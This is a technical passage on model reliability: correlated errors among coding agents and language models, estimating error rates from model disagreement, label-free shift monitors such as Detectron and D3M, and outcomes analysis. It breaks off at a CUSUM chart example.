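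The experiment covered one problem and small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, mostly written by people with little professional experience. Experience didn't obviously help, since the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may improve reliability less than it would if versions failed independently, and that its use where lives are at stake should wait for more evidence. The paper still provoked a dispute, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain that some supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed their work.

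Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for life-critical software, which must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, independence predicts that both will fail together once in a trillion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

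### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) describes this cost as a major obstacle to the approach. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students. They kept the specification, the 200-test screening and the million tests. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which produced one program. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the screening.

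Of these, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed on 429 of the same tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times in 1986, but the z-score of 29 still rules out chance.

Changing the programming language or the agent often did not change which tests failed. Among pairs from different agents for which φ could be calculated, 55% had φ = 1, meaning that they failed on exactly the same tests. For pairs from the same agent, the figure was 65%.

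The main cause was a geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) also contains them. With a permitted radius of 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

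When programs vote in groups of three, mean failures fall from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues call the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Most of that fall comes from one program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the roughly 18,600 failures across all 48 programs. Without it, the mean for a single program is about 173, so voting seems to reduce failures by closer to a quarter than two-thirds.

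| Failures in a million tests | Single programs | Voting trios |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Maximum | 10,469 | 419 |

The results, including the repeated 419, fit a group of 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 tests. Its members would form a majority in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios. If each of those trios failed 419 times and the rest never failed, the mean would be 130.96 failures per trio, almost exactly the reported 130.99.

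Voting protected against the one very bad program, which had passed all 200 screening tests. It also raised the share with no failures from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios. That protection is useful when no one can tell in advance which program is the bad one. However, voting did almost nothing about the mistake that many programs shared.

### A wider range of programming problems

Both experiments used a single, well-known specification. *A Systematic Methodology*, published in July 2026, covers 224 programming-contest problems, with solutions from twelve language models in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers left out problems that nearly every solution got right or nearly every solution got wrong, since those reveal little about shared errors. They also dropped any program that failed three basic tests.

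On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, 72% did, and the average z-score rose from 2.04 to 3.39. The z-score would have risen by nearly half even if φ had stayed the same, because z grows with the number of tests and each problem had about 21 edge cases but only ten ordinary tests. The researchers interpret the increases as a sign that failures become more alike on difficult inputs, which may be partly right.

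Voting among five programs raised reliability, the share of problems solved without a failed test, from 0.88 to 0.91. The 0.88 probably refers to ordinary inputs only, because just 68% of the programs that survived the filter passed every test. The increase was 44% of what independent programs would have gained, so they would have reached about 0.95. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of its possible gain, so adding two more hardly helped. The choice of language model affected these results far more than the programming language did, and prompt style made almost no difference.

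### When language models choose the same wrong answer

On a multiple-choice question, unlike a yes/no question, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. The auditor therefore also needs to measure how often the models give the same answer when both are wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one, with 71 models and four-option questions, the rate was 60%. Picking wrong options at random would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random picks. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

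If the running example had four options and this 60% applied, the models would give the same wrong answer on 98 of the 164 joint errors. Comparing their answers would expose the other 66 and the 236 cases where only the primary model was wrong, or about 75% of the primary model's errors.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, replacing both models with better ones will reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing the models' answers. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. Two strong models that both answer a mislabelled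 question correctly will be marked as sharing an error, and such questions make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as it improves.

The same problem affects automated grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. They found that this grader overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was often greatest for models from the grader's own company. The grader underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. A language model is therefore a poor source of labels for the independence test unless people have checked a sample of its grades.

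### A vote among fifteen models

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 language models on 305 four-option questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026). A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that majority voting "does not help".

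The vote was far better than picking one of the 15 models at random, which would score about 0.75 on average, and only four models beat it. Voting is a reasonable choice for someone who has no labelled questions and doesn't know which model is best. But anyone who has run the independence test already has labels and can use them to pick the best model.

The vote also scored well below the roughly 98% that a majority vote of fifteen independent models with these scores would achieve. Shared misconceptions don't account for all of the gap, since some of the hardest questions referred to documents the models hadn't received or to recent court rulings, and one had a misprint in an answer option.

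At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 people each picked one of four options at random, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group collectively "knows" the answer.

The 98.4% is a version of coverage, which Nagao and Machida use as an upper limit for object detectors. Their lower limit is the share of cases that all members get right. For the legal questions, the limits are 98.4% and 31%, which are too far apart to be very useful. The upper limit is more informative with two or three detectors, because a lucky guess is less likely.

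### Forecast errors that share an outcome

Numerical predictions are rarely exactly right, so they need a different measure. A common one is the correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors, but this can make the models look more alike than they are.

Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the probability of "yes" on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and reported the results in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

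But both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Every forecast between 0 and 1 has a negative error if the event happens and a positive error if it doesn't. If two people independently pick random probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 for questions that turn out "yes" half the time, their errors still have a correlation of 0.95.

A fairer comparison is with two forecasters who are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and whose forecasts are unrelated once the outcome is known. If B₁ and B₂ are their Brier scores (average squared errors) and q is the share of questions that turn out "yes", their errors have a correlation of

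√(B₁B₂) / (q(1 − q)).

Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, this is at least 4√(B₁B₂). The three models had Brier scores of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, so the average over the three pairs is at least 0.70. If 35% of the questions turned out "yes", the average would be 0.77, the same as the reported result.

This baseline is only a rough guide, because the models weren't well calibrated. Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For the remaining questions, the formula gives at least 0.93, well above the 0.78 that the paper reports. Even so, a correlation of 0.77 could arise largely because the future was uncertain for all the models, so it is not good evidence that they share mistakes. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared bias.

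A simple way to remove the effect is to correlate the forecasts separately for questions that turned out "yes" and "no", because the outcome is constant within each group and can't add to the correlation. The same caution applies to part of Kim and colleagues' study, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers subtracted one human rating from every model's rating, so a quirk in the human's judgement would appear as an error shared by all the models.

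### Whether mixing model families helps

The strongest evidence for mixing language models comes from the contest problems, where groups of five programs from a single model achieved 24% of the gain that independent failures would have given, while mixed groups achieved 44%. Some combinations were much better than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average z-score of 0.80, compared with 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two of the weaker models.

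Even so, the single-model groups were more reliable overall, at 0.94 against 0.91 for the mixed ones. This is probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that survived the filter, and so made up more of the single-model groups. Mixing models increased the benefit of voting, but not by enough to offset the weaker members.

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that if models fail independently, the best group consists of the most accurate models. If their errors are correlated, a less accurate model can add more to the group than a more accurate one. In one example, most of a group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% answered a true/false medical question incorrectly. Three of the four models in a group from four different companies answered it correctly, although that group's average accuracy was only 72%.

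They also show that correlation puts a floor under the error rate, however many models vote. They assume that each model's success depends partly on a shared difficulty and partly on its own luck, with ρ measuring the strength of the shared part. (ρ describes hidden scores behind the right and wrong answers, so it isn't the same as φ.) If every model has an error rate of ε below one half and every pair has the same ρ, the error rate can't fall below

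Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 90% accurate with ρ = 0.8, the floor is 7.6%. For models that are only 80% accurate but have ρ = 0.2, it is 3.0%. With enough votes, the less accurate but more varied group wins.

Turkmen and colleagues use this to select models. Starting with one model, they repeatedly add the one that provides the most information about the right answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. They report that, on two question-answering datasets and one of film reviews, this consistently did better than picking the most accurate models.

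Using models from different companies does not replace this measurement. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two models from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy and the other recorded factors. Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus's answers resembled Gemini's more than Claude Sonnet's, although Anthropic makes both Claude models. That comparison includes correct answers, so two strong models will look alike just because both are usually right.

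An engineer choosing a model to check the primary model should shortlist candidates from several model families, run them and the primary model on the same labelled cases, and compare how many of the primary model's errors each candidate catches and how many false alarms it raises. The sample should include many difficult and unusual cases, because models that rarely fail together in normal conditions may do so when conditions change.

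## Using disagreement to estimate how often a model is wrong

The independence test needs labelled cases, which are expensive to collect. Unlabelled cases are plentiful, and measuring the disagreement rate on them only requires running both models. Researchers have therefore tried to use that rate to estimate how often a model is wrong.

The rate at which two models disagree can differ from their error rate. If each is wrong on 4% of cases, they could disagree on no cases (if they make identical errors) or on as many as 8% (if they never fail on the same case). But in 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported that two networks trained on separate data usually disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even when both networks are trained on the same data and differ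 only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training examples.

They measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, using networks that had learned from 10,000 of them.

| What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and random start | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Random start only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
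| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

For pairs trained on the same data, the disagreement rate was about 3 percentage points lower than the error rate, so the estimate was roughly a tenth too low. The estimate is worse for networks that are even more alike. Doran and Reif's near-copies, for example, disagreed about half as often as each one was wrong.

### Why the two rates match

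Jiang and colleagues explain the match by the calibration of the networks as a group. If you train the same network many times, you can treat the share of networks that answer "yes" as the probability of "yes". The group is calibrated if "yes" is correct in 90% of the cases where 90% of the networks answer "yes", and likewise for every other percentage.

For a yes/no task, the proof has three steps:

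1. Take all the cases on which a share q of the networks answers "yes". For two networks picked at random, the chance that the first answers "yes" and the second "no" is q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely. They therefore disagree with probability 2q(1 − q).
2. Because the group is calibrated, a share q of these cases really are "yes", and a randomly picked network gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. The rest are really "no", and it gets each of those wrong with probability q. Its error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
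3. The two rates are equal for every value of q, so they are also equal over all the cases together.

If q is 0.9, the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 18%, but they match only on average. Pairs of networks disagree 18% of the time whatever the right answer is, while 10% of the networks are wrong when it is "yes" and 90% are wrong when it is "no". Calibration ensures that "yes" is right in 90% of these cases, which makes the average error rate 18%.

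For tasks with more classes, Jiang and colleagues prove the same result under a weaker condition, which averages calibration over all classes. They also show that the gap between the two rates can't exceed a measure of the group's calibration error. This limit was loose in practice, and for networks with different random starts it was 0.098, while the actual gap was 0.030.

The proof describes an average over many training runs, but an engineer usually has only one pair of models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) helps explain why one pair is often enough. Jordan trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test pictures, but most of this gap was luck with that particular test set. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the pictures were only 0.02 points better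 than average on the other half. Jordan proves that the variation in test-set scores follows from calibration. However, the runs do differ substantially in true accuracy when the test data come from a different source than the training data.

### A good estimate that exposes half the errors

Suppose two models each have an error rate of e on a yes/no task, and both are wrong on a share j of the cases. Only the first is wrong on e − j of the cases, and only the second is wrong on another e − j. These are the cases on which they disagree, so the disagreement rate is

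2(e − j).

If this equals e, then j = e/2, so half of each model's errors are joint errors. The proof gives the same figure, since two random networks are both wrong with probability q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q), which is half the error rate.

Suppose an engineer retrains the primary model in the system with 10,000 cases a day from a different random start and uses this twin as the checker. Each model is wrong on 400 cases a day. If the equality holds, they disagree on 400 cases, and the disagreement rate gives the correct error rate of 4%. But the twin is wrong on 200 of those cases, so the comparison exposes only 200 of the primary model's 400 errors, and both models make the other 200.

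The original checker, which was wrong on 6% of cases, would expose 94% of the primary model's errors if the two models' errors were independent. But its disagreement rate of 9.52% would be a poor estimate of the primary model's 4% error rate. A twin is better for estimating the error rate and a different kind of model is better for finding the errors, so an engineer who needs to do both may have to run two checkers.

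With more than two classes, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula gives only a minimum for j. For the CIFAR-10 networks with different random starts, j is at least 0.337 − 0.307/2 ≈ 0.18, so at least 54% of each network's errors were on pictures the other also got wrong.

### Why the estimate runs low on unfamiliar cases

Covariate shift can break calibration because the networks have to extrapolate. Networks that learned from the same data may extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong answer. Suppose that 90% of the networks answer "yes" for each case in a new group, but "yes" is correct for only 60% of the cases. Two networks disagree on 18% of the cases on average, but the average error rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%.

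Now suppose that an influx of unfamiliar cases doubles the errors of the primary model and its twin to 800 a day each, and that they share 300 of the 400 new errors. They now have 500 joint errors, so they disagree on 2 × (800 − 500) = 600 cases. The estimate rises from 4% to 6%, but the true rate is 8%. The comparison exposes 300 of the 800 errors, or 38%, down from 50%. If the models shared all the new errors, the disagreement rate wouldn't rise at all. It also doesn't rise under concept drift, because the models' inputs stay the same.

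Jiang and colleagues tested some shifts using photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on a large general set of images, the equality roughly held for all but three combinations. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

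Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theory gives little help in practice. They point out that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate the group would have if its probabilities were correct. If the networks give "yes" a probability of 0.9, for example, this rate is 18%. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that the error rate implied by a group's probabilities is right if those probabilities are right, which Kirsch and Gal prove in a few lines. It also applies to a single network that picks its answers at random according to its stated probabilities.

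They also found that calibration gets worse as disagreement rises, even on familiar data, so the estimate is least reliable when the disagreement rate is high, which is when an engineer most needs to know the error rate. Checking calibration on the new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted this point and added it to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism. They suggest that it may be safe to assume calibration for data that resemble the training data.

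Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested four ways of estimating accuracy from a model's confidence on unlabelled cases, using distribution shifts from 11 image datasets. Kirsch and Gal's argument implies that these methods rest on the same kind of information as disagreement. For models trained in ordinary ways, the methods overestimated accuracy in 70–88% of tests. These overestimates averaged 8 to 12 percentage points and grew as the models got worse.

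Estimates based on more detailed measures of disagreement still depend on calibration. In *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023), Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick compared 19 image classifiers on pictures altered by fog, blur and other effects, using a method that Christina Baek and colleagues proposed in 2022. The method plots each pair's disagreement rate on altered pictures against its rate on normal ones. The points often lie close to a straight line, and the models' error rates lie close to the same line. An engineer can fit the line without labels for the altered pictures, then use it to convert a known error rate on normal pictures into an estimate for the altered ones. In the 2023 study, the points became more scattered as calibration error rose, which made the line less useful.

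Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the plain count of different answers with measures that compare the full probabilities. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.55, both answer "yes", but the Hellinger distance between them, which can range from 0 to 1, is 0.44. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, it is 0.05. Hellinger distance gave the best error estimates for 17 of the 22 alterations that produced a clear line. But over all the alterations to CIFAR-10 pictures, including those without a clear line, the plain count had the lower median error. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect therefore has little reason to replace the plain count.

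### Finding the worst plausible error rate

Rosenfeld and Garg's own method estimates an upper limit on the error rate. It trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the primary model on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the two models' disagreement rate on new data minus their disagreement rate on old data.

If the critic were always right, the primary model's error rate would have risen by exactly this amount. The method assumes that the true rise is no larger. The reasoning is that the critic has deliberately sought disagreement, whereas the right answers don't depend on what the primary model predicts. The error rate on new data is then at most

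error rate on old data + disagreement discrepancy + a margin for sampling error.

Suppose the primary model's old error rate is 4%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 1% of old cases and 13% of new ones, a difference of 12 percentage points. With 10,000 cases of each kind, the margin at 99% confidence is 3.4 points, so the error rate on new cases is at most 4 + 12 + 3.4 = 19.4%. The true rate could be far lower. But if no critic can disagree much more on the new data than on the old, the limit is low, and the engineer has some evidence that the model still works.

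In the tests with ordinary training methods, the limit always held if the critic could use all of the primary model's internal features, but it was on average 28 percentage points from the true error rate. When the critic could use only the model's final scores, the limit held in 99% of tests and the average distance fell to 15 points. Without the sampling margin, the average distance was 8 points, but the limit held in only 76% of tests.

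The assumption is weaker for models whose training makes them represent old and new data similarly, because a critic has trouble disagreeing with them on new data while agreeing on old data. With such models, the limit based on final scores held in only 75% of tests. It can also fail under concept drift, since a critic's agreement with the primary model on old data can't show whether the right answers have changed.

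### Training models to disagree on a few new cases

Detecting a shift from the plain disagreement rate requires large batches. The primary model and its twin normally disagree on 400 of 10,000 cases, give or take about 20, so a rise to 600 is easy to see. In a batch of 50, the same shift raises the expected number of disagreements from two to three, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Some monitors search for models that fit the old data but disagree as much as possible on the new data, in the hope that even a small batch will reveal a shift.

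*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced an early monitor of this kind, called Detectron. It trains new classifiers of the same type as the primary model to answer correctly on the original labelled data and to disagree with the primary model on the new cases, with much less weight on disagreement. For a yes/no task, training for disagreement amounts to using the opposite of the primary model's answers as labels.

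The weight is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of new cases. With 20 new cases, disagreeing on all of them counts for 20/21, slightly less than getting one more old case right. A classifier therefore gains nothing by getting an old case wrong in order to disagree on new ones. Detectron trains several classifiers in turn, each to disagree with the primary model on the cases where all the earlier ones agreed with it. It then counts the cases on which at least one classifier disagrees with the primary model.

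A flexible classifier can disagree with the original model on some cases even if nothing has changed. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure on fresh cases from the old source and treats only the excess disagreement on the new cases as evidence of a shift. Ginsberg and colleagues designed it for covariate shift only. It also requires keeping the original training data, which may conflict with privacy rules, and training new classifiers for every check, which can be slow.

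### How D3M sets its alarm threshold

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces, avoids this retraining. It works in three steps.

1. **Train.** The developer trains the primary model with a special last layer that produces a range of possible scores for each class instead of a single score. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability over that range.
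2. **Calibrate.** The monitor draws a batch of held-out cases from the old data, without needing their labels. For each case, it draws scores at random from the last layer, turns them into probabilities and draws a label at random according to those probabilities. This gives one alternative set of answers for the batch. It repeats this 5,000 times and records the highest disagreement rate between any alternative set and the model's actual answers. Doing the same for 1,000 batches gives 1,000 maximum rates. The alarm threshold is the value that only a chosen share of them, α, exceeds.
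3. **Deploy.** The monitor collects a batch of new cases of the same size, finds its maximum disagreement rate in the same way, and raises an alarm if the rate reaches the threshold.

Suppose the batch size is 50 and α is 0.10. If 900 of the 1,000 maximum rates are below 24%, the threshold is 24%, or 12 cases. A new batch raises an alarm if any of its 5,000 alternative sets differs from the model's answers on at least 12 cases.

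About one unchanged batch in ten will also raise an alarm at this setting. If the system with 10,000 cases a day checked all of them in batches of 50, it would have about 20 false alarms a day. Checking one batch a day would reduce this to about three a month.

The alternative answers come from the primary model's own probabilities, so D3M largely measures how uncertain the model is. If the model is confidently wrong about the new cases, nearly all the alternative answers will match its own and the monitor won't raise an alarm. Kirsch and Gal identified the same weakness in the original equality.

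### Detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 cases

The researchers compared D3M with other monitors on three shifts that are known to reduce accuracy. In the first, a model that predicts heart disease is trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and then used on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The second replaces the CIFAR-10 test pictures with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set that other researchers collected in a similar way. In the third, a model that finds cancer in tissue slides is trained on slides from three hospitals and then used on slides from another hospital.

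The deep ensemble in the table is a set of networks trained from different random starts, combined with a statistical test for a change in their uncertainty. The figures are the share of batches that raised an alarm at α = 0.10.

| Shift and batch size | Deep ensemble | Detectron | D3M (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% ± 19 |
| Heart disease, 20 | 32% | 57% | 25% ± 28 |
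| Heart disease, 50 | 64% | 82% | 69% ± 33 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 10 | 33% | 37% | 40% ± 10 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 20 | 52% | 54% | 45% ± 10 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 50 | 68% | 83% | 74% ± 12 |
| Tissue slides, 10 | 14% | 97% | 89% ± 20 |
| Tissue slides, 20 | 26% | 100% | 93% ± 5 |
| Tissue slides, 50 | 82% | 96% | 99% ± 2 |

Detectron did better than D3M in six of the nine comparisons, but D3M needs neither the training data nor any retraining once the model is in use. On the tissue slides, both methods detected the shift from ten cases far more reliably than the deep ensemble did. On the other two shifts, every method in the table failed to detect the shift in most batches of ten.

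D3M's results on heart disease varied greatly between training runs. With batches of 50 cases, the average detection rate was 69% and the standard deviation was 33 percentage points. Some runs must therefore have produced much worse monitors than others, and a hospital that trained only one could not assume it would match the average. The average fell from 38% to 25% when the batch size doubled from 10 to 20. Results were more consistent with batches of 100 cases, where the average was 93% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and with batches of 200, where it was 99% with a standard deviation of 1 point.

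The paper also gives much narrower ranges for the other methods, such as 57% ± 5 for Detectron. These ranges are about as wide as chance alone would produce in 100 trials of a single trained model, so they may leave out differences between training runs.

Two choices probably make D3M's figures optimistic. First, the researchers repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on unchanged data, and counted only those runs. A real user could do the same, because measuring false alarms requires only old data. Second, the researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected shifts, which a real user couldn't do because they have no examples of future shifts.

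### Two tests on hospital records

A monitor should also not raise an alarm when the data change but the model still works. The researchers tested this on a model that predicted which patients would die within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals.

In the first test, the model learned from pre-2018 records, and the monitors checked each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell over this period, so the researchers counted any alarm as false. D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other monitors.

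In the second test, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, then added patients over 85 to the test group until they made up all of it. The model got worse as their share grew, and all the monitors, including D3M, detected the change. The shift was easy to detect, since the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, and checking the patients' average age would have revealed it. The first test shows more clearly what D3M adds, because a check that reacts to any change in the patients would have raised false alarms there.

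### What D3M's guarantees assume

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures* also offers mathematical guarantees, but they cover an idealised monitor that searches all models of a given type that fit the old data, while D3M only samples from the last layer. The proofs are for yes/no tasks with independently drawn cases and assume that the right answer for a given input never changes.

Under these assumptions, the false-alarm rate is at most slightly above α. The monitor will detect a harmful shift if it has enough new cases and if the largest disagreement it can find is greater on the new data than on the old. The second condition can fail when the primary model is poorly trained, because equally accurate models may then differ from it on so many old cases that the threshold is already very high. The detection rate then stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many new cases the monitor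 receives. Improving the primary model's accuracy on old data makes this failure less likely.

The guarantees also use a special definition of a harmful shift, which is that some model that is accurate on the old data disagrees with the primary model more on the new data than on the old. Such a shift makes the primary model's accuracy on the new data uncertain, but that accuracy may not have fallen. With very flexible models, most shifts meet this definition, because some model can nearly always be made to disagree.

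The paper adds a condition meant to close this gap. Let κ be a limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs can differ between the old and new data, and let ε be the primary model's error rate on the old data. According to the proof, accuracy has fallen if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε). But the inputs on which the two models disagree are a set of inputs, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ. The condition therefore can't be met if the primary model makes any errors on the old data, and the proof doesn't show that an alarm means lower accuracy.

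The reverse argument holds if the correct rule is among the models the monitor searches. When accuracy falls, that rule disagrees with the primary model more often than before, so the shift is harmful by the paper's definition. But after an alarm, someone still has to label some of the new cases to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

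## Comparing predictions with observed outcomes

Once the outcomes are known, engineers can measure the primary model's error rate directly instead of estimating it from disagreement between models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which US bank regulators issued jointly, calls this outcomes analysis. The practice is still uncommon in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

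### From a log to an alarm

The procedure has five steps.

1. When the model makes a prediction, save it with the time, the case's identifier, the inputs and the model's version.
2. When the outcome arrives, match it to the saved prediction.
3. Score the prediction as right or wrong, or by its residual or squared error.
4. Compare recent scores with those from a fixed reference period, such as the first months after the model passed its tests.
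5. Raise an alarm if the scores meet a rule that the team wrote down beforehand.

The order of the first two steps matters because only a prediction saved at the time shows what the system actually did. If a lender instead reruns old loan applications through the model once it knows who defaulted, the results may differ from the original predictions. Staff may have corrected an applicant's income after the loan went bad, which would give the model better information than it had at the time, or the team may have replaced the model.

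The reference period has to stay fixed because a slow decline is hard to see from one month to the next. An error rate that rises by 0.2 percentage points a month goes from 4% to 8.6% in 23 months.

Writing the rule down in advance stops people from choosing a threshold after seeing the results. It also helps whoever maintains the model next. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, reports that engineers often set alert rules by personal judgement and record them only in chat messages or private notes. Badly chosen thresholds then produce so many alerts that people stop paying attention to them.

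A good rule specifies how much degradation matters as well as how sure the team must be that it is real. With 100,000 scored cases in each period, a rise in the error rate from 4.0% to 4.2% is too large to attribute to chance, but few users would notice it. Dolin and colleagues therefore test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance that the user sets. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the rise to 4.2% wouldn't trigger an alarm.

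They recommend running this test only after another test has found a change in the data. If the first test is too weak to detect the change, the team won't run this one, even if accuracy has fallen. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* also warns that some failures produce no detectable shift. A team that already has outcomes can test performance regularly, whether or not the inputs appear to have changed.

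### Matching the statistic to the error

A single score can hide what has gone wrong. The table lists four errors that show up in different statistics.

| Error | Example | Statistic that shows it | Statistic that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Forecasts are too low every day | Average residual | Rank correlation |
| Spread | Forecasts miss by more, equally in both directions | Standard deviation of the residuals | Average residual |
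| Calibration | Events given a 20% chance happen 40% of the time | Predicted and observed rates, compared within bands of probability | AUC |
| Ranking | Risky cases no longer get higher scores than safe ones | AUC or rank correlation | Average prediction compared with the overall rate |

Suppose a delivery forecast has residuals of 10, 8, 12, 9 and 11 over five days. The average is 10 and the values barely vary, so adding 10 to every forecast would remove most of the error. If the residuals were 20, −18, 15, −22 and 5 instead, the average would be zero, which on its own would make the model look perfect. The standard deviation, about 17, shows how unreliable those forecasts are. The average squared residual equals the squared bias plus the variance, so it rises with either problem but doesn't show which one is present.

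AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. If a fault halves every probability the model gives, AUC stays the same because the order of the cases doesn't change. But a patient whose true risk is 40% now gets a score of 20%, and a hospital that treats only patients who score above 30% will send that patient home. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but can't help the hospital decide whom to treat first.

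Yes/no predictions can also be biased, with one kind of error more common than the other. The primary model in the running example makes 400 errors a day, which might be 200 missed "yes" cases and 200 false "yes" answers. If these change to 350 and 50, the error rate is still 4%, but the harm may be much greater, so teams should count the two kinds of error separately.

Bank regulators combine two statistics for the same reason. One test in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, compares two calculations of a trading desk's daily profit or loss over 250 days. One comes from the desk's risk model and the other from the systems the bank uses to value its positions. A desk passes comfortably if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions,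 below 0.09. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic above 0.12 is a failure.

A risk model that always predicted half the true profit or loss would have a perfect rank correlation of 1. If profits and losses followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the model's Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be about 0.16, so the desk would fail. A model that predicted the right set of values but on the wrong days would have a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of zero, but the rank correlation would detect the error.

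### Adding up evidence with a CUSUM chart

Labelling all 10,000 cases a day would cost too much, so suppose the team audits 100 chosen at random. At the normal error rate of 4%, it finds four errors a day on average. Then conditions change and the rate rises to 8.6%.

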